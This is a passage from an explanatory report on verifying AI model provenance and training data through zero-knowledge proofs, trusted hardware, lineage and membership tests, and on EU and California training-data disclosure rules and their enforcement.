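Re-running also means showing somebody the weights and the data, which the same work warns developers may be reluctant to do for commercial reasons. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Shavit suggested that the two sides agree on a neutral group of computers that both trust and do the checking there. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, similarly makes checking in a facility cut off from outside networks its tentative plan A, with zero-knowledge proofs as plan B for when they mature.

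### Proving the arithmetic

Checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of the work in training is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer claims that A times B equals C:

```
A = 1 2     B = 2 0     C =  4  6
    3 4         1 3         10 12
```

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 5 and 7. Multiplying B by them gives 10 and 26, and multiplying A by that result gives 62 and 134. Multiplying C by 5 and 7 also gives 62 and 134, so the claim that A times B equals C passes. If the developer had written 13 instead of 12 in C, the last step would have given 62 and 141. For tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, recomputing A times B takes a billion small multiplications, but this check takes three million. A false table can pass only if the random numbers cancel the error, which is practically impossible when they come from a large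 enough range.

Zero-knowledge systems use a more elaborate method that keeps the numbers hidden. The developer first *commits* to the weights, the data and every intermediate result by computing short strings that fix these values without revealing them. The system then derives random challenges by hashing those strings, so the developer can't pick convenient ones. The developer answers the challenges, and the verifier checks the answers against the strings. For functions that don't reduce to adding and multiplying, the system publishes a table of every allowed input and output, and the developer proves that each pair in the calculation appears in the table.

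The verifier does little work, but the developer has to account for every intermediate value. For a model with 7 billion weights, proving a single fine-tuning step uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, according to Xia and colleagues. The proving process fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the system handles one layer at a time.

Early systems handled small networks. *zkDL* (2023) claimed the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. A later system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

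Proofs of training became feasible for language models when researchers limited them to fine-tuning with adapters, which leaves the base model's weights fixed. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved complete fine-tuning steps of this kind on one GPU. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) added proofs about which data the developer was allowed to use. Liang's team instead left out the training altogether.

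| System | What the proof covers | Weights in the model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | One fine-tuning step on one example | 3 to 13 billion | 122–249 seconds, plus 156–554 for the commitments |
| Akgül and colleagues | One fine-tuning step, with rules about the data | Not stated | 17–31 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | The model's score on text an auditor picks | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41–131 seconds, for the main operations only |

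Proving a step in Liao's system takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. Suppose the health company from the earlier example fine-tunes on 10,000 clinical notes, one note per step. Proving the run would take one GPU 14 to 29 days, depending on the model, not counting the time for the commitments. The hospital could check each step in less than four seconds, or all 10,000 in roughly five to ten hours.

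### Binding the fine-tuning to its data

The 2025 scheme by Akgül and colleagues comes closest to a lineage attestation. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the base model, the dataset and a *manifest*. Each example in the dataset's Merkle tree includes its source, licence and the version of the code that cleaned it. The manifest lists the training settings and rules, such as a limit of 5% on medical examples in each pass through the data.

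The program then draws batches, either in a public order that the verifier can regenerate or in a hidden order. For each step, the developer proves that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the program changed the weights as declared. The system then folds the step proofs into one. For the 10,000 steps in one pass through the data, folding took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs and produced a 2.6-megabyte proof that a laptop could check in 0.13 seconds. The final proof for a whole run was about 4 megabytes and took 0.18 seconds to check. When the researchers changed a training setting partway through, the proof failed.

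Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the training has to use rounded values. Rounding raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%. The models' answers scored almost the same as those of ordinary fine-tuned models.

The speed is harder to judge, because the researchers don't name the base model or give its size. If each proof covered one of their training batches of 64 examples, their system handled the whole batch in about a seventh of the time that Liao's needed for one example with its smallest model. The base model may have been much smaller, so until someone repeats the experiment with a named model, the table's first row is the safer guide to how long proofs take.

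The proof is also easy to mistake for evidence that the labels are accurate. It can show that at most 5% of the examples carried the label "medical", but whoever prepared the dataset wrote the labels. If the health company leaves the label off half its notes, the proof can still verify even if more than 5% of the examples are medical. Licence labels have the same problem, because the scheme includes no inspection of the data.

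Similar tools can answer questions that come up later. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to the data and the weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then request any calculation over the data and weights, along with a proof that the result is correct. A novelist could in principle have an auditor search the committed texts for a novel without the developer handing them over. But the search wouldn't find a text that the developer used without committing to it.

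Zero-knowledge proofs hide the data and the weights but usually not the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that this procedure, often a trade secret, is essentially written into the public part of the proof.

### How far from the largest models?

Llama 3.1 has about 31 times as many weights as the largest model in the table, and its developer trained all of them, not just an adapter. If a proof took 1,000 times the original computation, proving a 90-day training run would take the same machines about 250 years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that put the overhead for large-scale training at about 500,000 times, and at that rate the proof would take more than 120,000 years.

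Under one proposal, the developer would prove only samples of the training computation. During training, the developer would publish hashes of selected intermediate results at every step. An auditor would later pick a step and some random entries, and the developer would re-run that step and prove that those entries were right. If 1% of the entries were wrong, a check of 4,605 random entries would miss the error only about once in 10^20 tries. The auditor's own devices would also record the traffic between machines, so that the developer couldn't publish hashes for a run that never took place.

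Peigné-Lefebvre's team estimates the developer's extra cost at 2% to 10% of the budget and thinks a working version could be ready in about three years. Nobody has built it, and the team lists thirteen open problems. They think the riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of a training step that works out how to change each weight, and write that nobody has done this for a network of a million weights or more. Liao's system did prove a backward pass through models with billions of weights, but it used rounded whole numbers and changed only the adapter. The team wants to prove the exact arithmetic that the GPUs performed, which is harder. Their first design also excludes reinforcement learning and models that use only part of their weights for each word, and many of the newest models depend on both.

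Proving that a particular model produced a particular answer is easier than proving how a model was trained, and it is quickly getting faster. Xia and colleagues list a system that took about 13 minutes to process 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) on a model with 13 billion weights, or 2.5 tokens a second. They also list a company's 2026 result of 53 tokens a second on a model with 31 billion weights, though on a newer GPU. Training proofs could improve in a similar way, since much of the arithmetic is the same.

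Liang's team avoids the problem by proving how well the model performs instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Fixing the weights first stops the developer from tuning the model to the test. The computation needed doesn't grow with the length of the training run. But this is a product test, done without showing the auditor the weights, and it doesn't establish the model's lineage, since a copy of a competitor's model would get the same score as the original.

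### Hardware that signs a report

The maker of a trusted processor typically builds a secret key into each chip. When a developer loads a training program into the chip's protected area, called an *enclave*, the chip hashes the program, runs it and signs a report that contains the hash. The program can add hashes of the data it read and the weights it produced to the report. A verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, compares the program's hash with that of code it has inspected, and compares the weights' hash with that of the released model.

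This adds little computation because the chip does the training once and doesn't have to prove every multiplication. In their fine-tuning experiments, Akgül and colleagues ran part of the software in an enclave, which added 3% to 6% to the running time, or about 7 to 14 hours on a ten-day run. The enclave held only the software that picks the examples and sets up the training. The intermediate results stayed outside, and the zero-knowledge proof was used to check the arithmetic. Their figure doesn't cover putting the GPUs' work inside the protected area as well, which might add more time.

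The verifier has to trust the chip maker, the chip's design and the program in the enclave. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a handful of companies own the designs, so a government might have to rely on a firm in a rival country. They estimate that chips built specifically for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators. Chip makers also earn their money from the developers whose claims the chips would support. Researchers have published weaknesses in some transcript schemes and some trusted hardware, so a verifier needs to know exactly which version produced the evidence.

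An enclave's one advantage over the logs in the previous section is that a program writes the record instead of a person. Its report would still not show whether a dataset labelled "licensed books" was licensed, because the enclave only reads the files it receives.

The report also covers only the programs that ran in the enclave. A developer could train one model on other computers, collect its answers to a million questions, and use them as training data for a new model in the enclave. The report would correctly show that the new model started from random weights and was trained on that file. The same run would also pass a check by transcript or zero-knowledge proof, for the same reason. The start-up that trained model D on C's answers could therefore use any of the three methods to prove its claim to have trained from scratch.

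Ruling this out means showing that something did not happen elsewhere. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking a data centre's work for a property that running finished models has and training a large new model lacks, rather than counting the centre's computation. The check could expose a large hidden training run, but producing a million answers would probably pass because it is ordinary use of a finished model.

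## Can a model's ancestry be read from the model itself?

Transcripts and proofs of training exist only if the developer agrees to produce them. A *lineage test* instead compares the finished model with a suspected relative, much as a laboratory compares a fish fillet with a reference sample. What an examiner can learn depends mostly on what they can access.

| Test | What the examiner needs | What counts as evidence |
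|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Both models' weights | The numbers are too alike for independent training |
| Comparing answers | The ability to question both models | The models agree more often than strangers do |
| Checking the fine-tuning path | Both models' weights, and test questions from the supposed parent's owner | The changes between the models look like fine-tuning of that parent |

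An outsider who suspects a model like Cursor's Composer 2, whose weights the company kept to itself, has only the answers to go on.

### Comparing weights

The simplest method compares two models' weights position by position, as Korean developers did with Naver's vision encoder. A copier can defeat it by rearranging the weights. If a layer adds the outputs of two neurons, 3 and 5, swapping the neurons gives 5 + 3, so the model behaves exactly as before even though every weight belonging to those neurons has moved. If the copier does this throughout the model, a position-by-position comparison will make the two models look unrelated.

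Ritch's Spanner method, which uncovered the doubtful parent labels on Hugging Face, avoids this problem by comparing what each layer does to a vocabulary that both models share. Its distance is 0 for models that differ only by such rearrangements and about 1.57 for unrelated ones. Ritch tested it on 83 documented pairs of parent and child models and 2,625 pairs of models from different laboratories. With the threshold set so that 1% of the unrelated pairs would match, the method found 82 of the 83 child models. It missed Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta made by cutting down a larger Llama model and then distilling it. When Ritch also included unrelated models from the same laboratory among the unrelated pairs, the share of child models found fell to 94%.

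This method needs about 17 hours and $30 of computing to compare 1,000 models of 8 billion weights each, not counting the downloads. An older method that found every related pair in its own benchmark would need 86 days. The networking company Cisco also offers a free tool of this kind, the Model Provenance Kit, which runs on ordinary processors and includes a starter set of base-model fingerprints.

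The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't show which is the parent. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that the number of extreme values among a model's weights grows during pretraining and shrinks during fine-tuning. If two related models are both fine-tunes, the one with more extreme values is therefore probably the older. Combining this with distances, they rebuilt family trees for more than 500 models, most of them image classifiers made for the study. In trees three levels deep, they got 83% to 100% of the links right, including the direction, depending on how the models had been fine-tuned. In a five-level tree of 121 models, they got 79%.

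The researchers had told the program how many families there were and whether each model came from pretraining or fine-tuning, information an examiner may not have. The method also gives each model only one parent, so it can't handle merges. It misplaced one of five real versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose history the model pages describe.

### Comparing answers

Any two competent models will often give the same answer, so agreement alone proves little. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, therefore also measure how often the suspect agrees with *control models*, which are similar in purpose but known not to be its ancestors. They give every model the same random snippets of text and compare only the next token (roughly, the next word).

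Suppose a suspect matches its supposed parent on 1,500 of 3,000 snippets, and the closest control matches on 900. The gap is 20 percentage points, while chance would typically produce a gap of about one point. If the closest control had matched on 1,490, the gap would be too small to distinguish from chance.

They ran the test on two collections with more than 600 models in all, the largest of which had 4 billion weights. With 3,000 snippets, 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the real descendants. In the larger collection, going from 500 to 2,000 snippets raised the share of descendants found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of correct matches from 95% to 92%. With more snippets, the test also detects the faint resemblance between models that merely learned from similar text.

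The controls matter even more. With only four controls, picked at random, the share of correct matches fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other, which included specialised models. If all the controls are general chatbots, a coding model will look related to any other coding model. Food Forensics raised this objection to the tomato test, which seemed to rest on a single reference sample from Xinjiang.

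Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look instead for shared mistakes, as a teacher might when checking whether one student copied another. They choose 40 multiple-choice questions on which the source model consistently gives a particular wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom gives. Then they ask the suspect model the same questions. In their illustration, a descendant of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same wrong answer as its source on 39 of the 40. An unrelated model did so on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options.

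Across 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs at a 1% false-match rate, and the method of Nikolić and colleagues found 19.4%. The gap is partly because the source was often questioned in plain text and the suspect through a chat format, which changes the wording of answers. With plain text throughout, the older method ranked the pairs slightly better overall, though Stemma still found more of the related pairs at the 1% rate. The mixed formats are more realistic, however, because someone testing a commercial chatbot usually can't choose the format.

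Neither team tested its method against a developer who was trying to hide a model's ancestry. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew which public question set they use could retrain a model to answer those questions differently.

### What further training erases

Ritch also measured how far various kinds of related models diverge, both in their weights and in their answers, using an existing method called PhyloLM for the answers. The two scales aren't comparable, so each column should be judged against its own bottom rows.

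| Relationship | Distance by weights | Distance by answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Merged model and a parent | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Base model and the same model after further pretraining | 1.44 | 0.43 |
| Student and teacher in distillation | 1.57 | 0.99 |
| Unrelated, same laboratory | 1.57 | 0.78 |
| Unrelated, different laboratories | 1.57 | 1.16 |

Ordinary fine-tuning and merging leave plenty of evidence in both columns. Long further pretraining removes most of the resemblance in the weights, but the answers stay fairly close. These figures are medians, and some groups are small, with only nine pairs in the further-pretraining row.

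Weights are more reliable evidence than answers for a developer facing a false accusation, because training on the same text doesn't make two models' weights match. The Pythia research models include two training runs on nearly identical text. The distance between their weights was 0 at the start, 1.46 after 4,000 of 143,000 steps, and 1.55 by the end, almost as large as between unrelated models. In the table, the answers of unrelated models from one laboratory look closer than those of a student model and its teacher.

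A fainter trace, left by a model's random starting weights, may last longer. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on this trace. The researchers took descendants of two base models with different random starts and trained them all further on the same text. The fingerprint still separated the two families, while older methods mostly responded to how similar the training texts were. The researchers also tried it on descendants of Llama 2 that had received 5 million to 500 billion further tokens of training.

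### Does the fine-tuning fit the parent?

Two models from one family can look alike without either being the other's parent. A company could exploit this by presenting a model's grandparent as its parent to claim credit. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, designed a test for such cases. For a supposed parent and child, it works roughly like this:

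1. Subtract the child's weights from the parent's, and add the difference to the weights from which the parent's own training began. This gives a third model, which stands for what fine-tuning changed.
2. Put the same questions to all three models and turn their answers into lists of numbers.
3. Use a small network, trained on known parents and children, to combine the child's list with the third model's.
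4. Score how closely the combination matches the parent's list.

If a model came from the claimed parent, the knowledge it kept and the knowledge it lost should together account for the parent's knowledge. In a test of this idea on image classifiers, true parents mostly scored 0.83 to 0.88, grandparents around 0.55, great-grandparents around 0.4, and unrelated models below 0.2. On two families of language models, with 27 and 51 members, the test found 97% and 99% of true links and wrongly accepted 2% and 1% of false ones. Results were similar on 20 more models from four other families. The test still worked after small random changes to the weights, but deleting half of a language model's weights badly weakened both the test and the model.

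The test needs more access than any other in this section. Shang and colleagues assume that the owner gives a trusted authority the parent's weights, its starting weights and a set of test questions, and that the authority gets the suspect's weights through a legal complaint. They also assume that a platform keeps the parent's records, so that a false claimant can't alter them. Starting weights can be hard to obtain, and for Llama the researchers had to use the published base model instead.

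Even a method that always identified a model's parent could not confirm which data the developer used, because the parent is the same whether the model was fine-tuned on stolen or licensed clinical notes.

### Students and teachers

Cisco published a definition of descent with its tool because reviewers often disagree about whether two models are related. Under this definition, two models are related if a chain of derived weights connects them, and distillation counts as a link. Models aren't related just because they share a design, a vocabulary or training data, or because they are different sizes in one product family. The definition seems sensible, but comparing weights can't detect distillation.

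Comparing the models' answers helped less than one might expect. In seven cases, Ritch could compare the answers of a student, its teacher and the student's base model. The students' median distance from their teachers was 0.99, compared with 0.80 for the base models before distillation. Seven cases are too few to show that distillation leaves no trace, but they show that a general similarity test can miss it.

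Shang's team distilled a descendant of an image classifier into a small network of a different design, which should hide the link. They then distilled that network back into the original design and ran their lineage test on the result. When the small network was 65% accurate, against 90% for the original, the test found the link 76% of the time. At 49% accuracy, it found the link 36% of the time. The higher detection rate for the more accurate copy is encouraging, since a thief presumably wants a good copy, but it may not carry over to large language models.

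A more basic difficulty is that chatbots' answers are now widespread on the public web. A new model that phrases things like ChatGPT may have learned from ChatGPT directly or from web pages where people posted its answers. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its true descendant.

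So the companies that complain of distillation rely on other evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It said it had identified the laboratories from network addresses and other details of the requests. These are records of who sent the requests, not tests of the resulting models. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee the same month. DeepSeek had answered a similar accusation in 2025, during the review of a paper in *Nature*. It said its R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web text used to train its base model would have included some AI-generated material.

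Both that reply and the accusation are hard to refute from outside. Anthropic's logs could show that somebody collected the answers, but only the laboratory's own files could show that a particular model was trained on them.

### Was this text in the training set?

A novelist who thinks a model was trained on her book has no second model to compare it with, but she can use a *membership test*. This measures how easily the model predicts a text, since models tend to predict text they trained on better than other text. When Michael Duan and colleagues tried several of these tests on large language models in 2024, most did barely better than guessing.

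The test's error rate is a harder problem. If the model predicts her sentences unusually well, it may have trained on the book, but her style may also be conventional, or reviewers may have quoted her at length. To tell these apart, she would need to know how well the same model would have done if the developer had left the book out. Nikolić and colleagues note that this comparison requires training models with and without the text, which is expensive. For a leading model it would cost millions. Comparing the book with newer novels doesn't solve the problem, because they also differ from hers in subject and vocabulary. Without a valid comparison, nobody knows how often the test gives a high score when the developer didn't use the book, so a high score can't serve as proof unless the model also recites whole pages.

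Random shuffling can supply the missing comparison. Developers usually shuffle their training texts, and models remember later texts slightly better than earlier ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues use this to let a laboratory test whether another model descends from its own. The laboratory checks whether the suspect model predicts late texts better than early ones, then repeats the calculation with the list shuffled into, say, 999 other orders. If the true order gives the strongest link between position and prediction among all 1,000 orders, the chance of that happening with an unrelated model is one in 1,000. The test needs no assumptions about the texts, because the laboratory did the shuffling itself.

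Researchers tried the test on more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six, the chance of a link that strong arising by coincidence was at most about one in 100 million. A laboratory can also test a suspicious piece of writing without access to the model behind it. A few hundred tokens can be enough if the laboratory repeats the last part of its own model's training several times with the data in different orders.

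This shows that a model descends from a training run, not that a particular book was in the training data, and only the laboratory knows the order. But a novelist could use the same principle for her next book. She could draw a random number, print it in the e-book and later check whether a model predicts it better than 9,999 others she might have drawn. A model that had never seen the number would pass this test by chance one time in 10,000. However, a model trained on the book might not have memorised the number, and the method does not work for books already in print.

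A developer can also build tracing into a model. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on five datasets, each with its own tag, so that a secret trigger makes the model identify the dataset behind an answer. The models identified the right dataset more than 95% of the time. This helps an honest developer find the source of an unwanted behavior, but a dishonest developer would leave the pirated books untagged.

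### One right match, ten wrong ones

Even a low error rate can produce mostly wrong matches when there are many candidates. Suppose a licensor finds an unlabelled model and compares it with 1,000 possible parents, one of which is the real one. With a 1% false-match rate, about ten of the other 999 will match by mistake. If the real parent matches too, a candidate chosen at random from the matches has roughly a 9% chance of being the parent. If the real parent isn't on the list, every match is wrong. The same base-rate problem explains why so many of the flagged food lots were honest.

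A test's false matches are harder to notice when there are few candidate ancestors. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports matching all 76 derived models to the right one of six base families. With five wrong families per model, even a test with a 1% error rate per comparison would make a false match for only about one model in 20.

Examiners can demand stronger evidence as the list of candidates grows. Nikolić and colleagues consider only the closest candidate and require it to beat all the others. For 1,000 comparisons with an overall error limit of 5%, the strictest threshold is one in 20,000. This limits chance matches but doesn't account for real resemblance between unrelated models. Requiring a match on weights as well as answers should help, because unrelated models from the same laboratory can give similar answers but don't share weights. If the two tests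 erred independently, the ten wrong matches per search would fall to about one in every ten searches.

Searching in the other direction, from a model to its descendants, is worse. Ritch counted 441,895 text-generating models on Hugging Face in November 2026. A licensor who screened them all at a 1% error rate would have about 4,400 false matches to sort out. Nobody has shown that any test except the shuffling test can do much better, because the benchmarks are too small. Stemma's benchmark had 672 unrelated pairs, and a test that made no mistakes on them could still have a true error rate of about 0.4%, enough for some 2,000 false matches. With the shuffling test, a laboratory that accepted only results with a one in 100 million chance of coincidence could screen the whole site and have less than a 1% chance of accusing anyone wrongly.

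The benchmarks also consist largely of models whose makers documented the parents, since examiners need to know the right answers. Bin Adil and Aamir built theirs from 15 such models because the parent labels on Hugging Face were what they wanted to audit. Such a sample leaves out developers who hide a model's parent, so the real error rates for their models are probably higher.

### Who should pay for a mistake?

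Cisco labels a doubtful pair of models as unrelated, reasoning that a false match leads straight to a licensing accusation or an incident notice, while other checks may still catch a link that the test missed. That rule is right for accusations. The accuser should pay for the proof, including a second, different test before going public. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn against using Stemma's score as the sole basis for enforcement.

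The rule doesn't suit a security recall. If a hospital learns that a popular base model contains a backdoor, it should treat doubtful matches among its own models as related until someone has examined them. Checking ten false matches at half an hour each would take five hours, and missing a real one might do much more harm.

Who made the claim also matters. Shang and colleagues cite the legal principle that "he who asserts must prove" to explain why a model's owner should supply the evidence against a suspected copy. By the same principle, a developer that enters a contest claiming to have trained its model from scratch should hand over the weights and pay for the comparison, instead of waiting for volunteers to find a match. The principle is hard on the novelist, because she makes the claim and the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Unless a court can order the developer to open its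 training records, she will usually lose even if the model trained on her book.

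## Who checks what AI developers declare?

The novelist's difficulty is that the developer holds the records. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have responded by requiring developers to publish an account of their training data, whether or not anyone sues. In both places, the developer writes the account.

### The European form

The EU's AI Act has rules for *general-purpose* models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2025, a company that puts a new one on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training content, even if it gives the weights away. Companies with older models have until August 2027. They all use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers the original training, fine-tuning and descent from earlier models.

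| Subject | What the company must state | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges | The exact amount and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | The name of each large one | The names of the small ones |
| Scraped websites | The top 10% of domain names, by amount of content | The other 90%, and all individual works |
| Licensed data | Whether it has any, and of what type | Who licensed it and what it contains |
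| Other private datasets | The names that are already public | The other names |
| Base model | Its name, if it was on the EU market | The data behind it, which belongs in its own summary |
| AI-generated training data | The name of the model that wrote it, if that was on the market | The questions and answers themselves |

Some of these answers reveal very little. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a developer that used the equivalent of 20,000 novels ticks the same box as one that used 2,000 times as much. The domain list would be more informative. If a developer scraped a million websites, it would have to name 100,000 of them, probably including most of the large ones. A novelist's site would probably be left off the list. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular site, but developers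 can refuse.

The base-model entry would have helped in Cursor's case. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on these duties if its own training used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Cursor says its training used about three times as much computing as Kimi's. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in the EU, Cursor must name Kimi in a summary.

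The health company in the earlier example, which fine-tunes model A on clinical notes, would use far less than a third, so it owes no summary. The hobbyist who averages two models probably doesn't either. The start-up that trains model D on the hobbyist's model might have to name that model, but there would be no summary to link to. As under European food law, each company looks one step back, except that here the smallest companies don't have to.

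The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules and may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly. The notice says the office will not check whether a developer trained on specific content. Rights holders have to pursue that question in court or through mediation.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. If the yearly chance of detection were 5%, as in the food examples, that fine would deter a false statement worth less than €15 million a year. The real chance is probably lower, because nobody routinely looks for false statements about content.

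### Eighty summaries

Companies were slow to publish summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five by 12 January 2026. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none at that stage, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* on Tech Policy Press. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 Pro briefly described its data. The description included data that Google "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations", which could cover almost anything (quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*).

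The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 summaries. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, and the office contacted those that hadn't published a summary, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores a request can get a second one, and then a fine.

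The AI Accountability Lab's running count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries. It also lists 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that the Lab thinks need a summary but for which it found none. In early August, MiniMax was the only Chinese company for which the Lab could find a summary, and the list now includes ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. Some of the increase comes from newer models, but the timing suggests that the threat of fines also had an effect.

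The Lab has graded 64 of the summaries on 242 questions. Only six got an A or A+ for transparency, all from four European developers: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Aleph Alpha. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. On the same two measures, Anthropic's summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got C and D+, and Google's for Gemini 3 Pro got C+ and C. Microsoft's Phi-4 came last with D and F.

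AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes problems with the August batch. No developer named the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most said that they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which of its dated versions, so nobody could check whether a particular page was included. Some developers used noncommittal wording. Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a given date, and Microsoft that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content. Google covered whole families of models in a single document, even where the models had been trained quite differently.

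Several companies, including Mistral, also left out the names of their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. That omission does more harm than it seems to. A website's server records which crawlers visit and how much they take, and the developer doesn't control those records. If the developer names its crawler and its largest sources, a newspaper can compare the list with its own logs, much as an inspector can compare a farm's sales with its buyers' invoices. Without either name, there is nothing to compare. (Even a perfect match would show only that the developer collected the pages, since it might have thrown them away before training.)

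The Lab's grades measure how well a company filled in the form. The Lab doesn't charge companies for grading them, which removes one reason for leniency, but it can't see the training data, so a detailed and entirely false summary could get an A+. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares such rules to nutrition labels and argues that lawmakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. Nutrition labels are much easier to verify than training summaries, because a laboratory can measure the sugar in the food. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) adds that even a full list of a dataset's contents would not reveal the practices and reasoning behind it.

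The most promising part of the European system may be its tip lines. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with AI developers, and a separate channel for companies that build products on their models. A competitor's tip probably exposed Randy Constant's grain fraud, and the staff who loaded a model's training data are the ones who know which books it included.

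### California and xAI

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include who owns the data, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it contains copyrighted material. They do not include the name of a base model, so Cursor could have covered all twelve without mentioning Kimi. The law names no agency to check the summaries.

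Elon Musk's xAI sued to block California's AI training data law in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). The suit relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect speech, property and due process (IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*). On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues because xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that the decision does not establish that the law is constitutional.

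xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Groups that support the law, including the Knight Institute, which works on free speech, filed briefs in July (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a decision before the end of the year. Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply, according to the same page, and xAI itself has published summaries in Europe for two of its Grok models.

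The trade-secret argument against publishing a list of datasets is weaker if developers can disclose the list privately. An organic farmer shows seed invoices and sales records to an inspector, but not to shoppers. A developer could likewise show its full list to an auditor and publish only the auditor's conclusion. That would protect the secret, but the public would have to rely on the auditor.

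### Where was the model produced?

US government buyers have come closest to asking about national origin. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, published a draft clause for AI purchases that would have required contractors to disclose the AI systems they used on a contract, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "American AI Systems" as those "developed and produced in the United States".

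That definition doesn't settle a case like Composer 2. An American company did most of the training, by its own measure of computing, but it started from Chinese weights. A contractor could call the result American and a rival could dispute that, both in good faith. South Korea's ministry avoided this problem by requiring newly initialised weights. A similar American rule would also be partly testable, because comparing weights usually detects fine-tuning, but the contractor would have to hand over the weights.

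Industry objected strongly to the draft, and GSA proposed a heavily revised version in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The new clause applies to large language models that process government data. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) summarizes its subjects as data protection, intellectual property and the ethical development of AI. The clause was still a proposal at that point, so contractors had no final rule to follow on a model's origin.

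### Paying for a label

Developers who want to show that they licensed their data can also go to a private certifier. The best known is Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded in January 2024 by Ed Newton-Rex, who had left Stability AI because he disagreed with its view that training on copyrighted work without permission is fair use. To get the label, a developer's training data must be licensed, owned by the developer, in the public domain, or under a suitable open licence.

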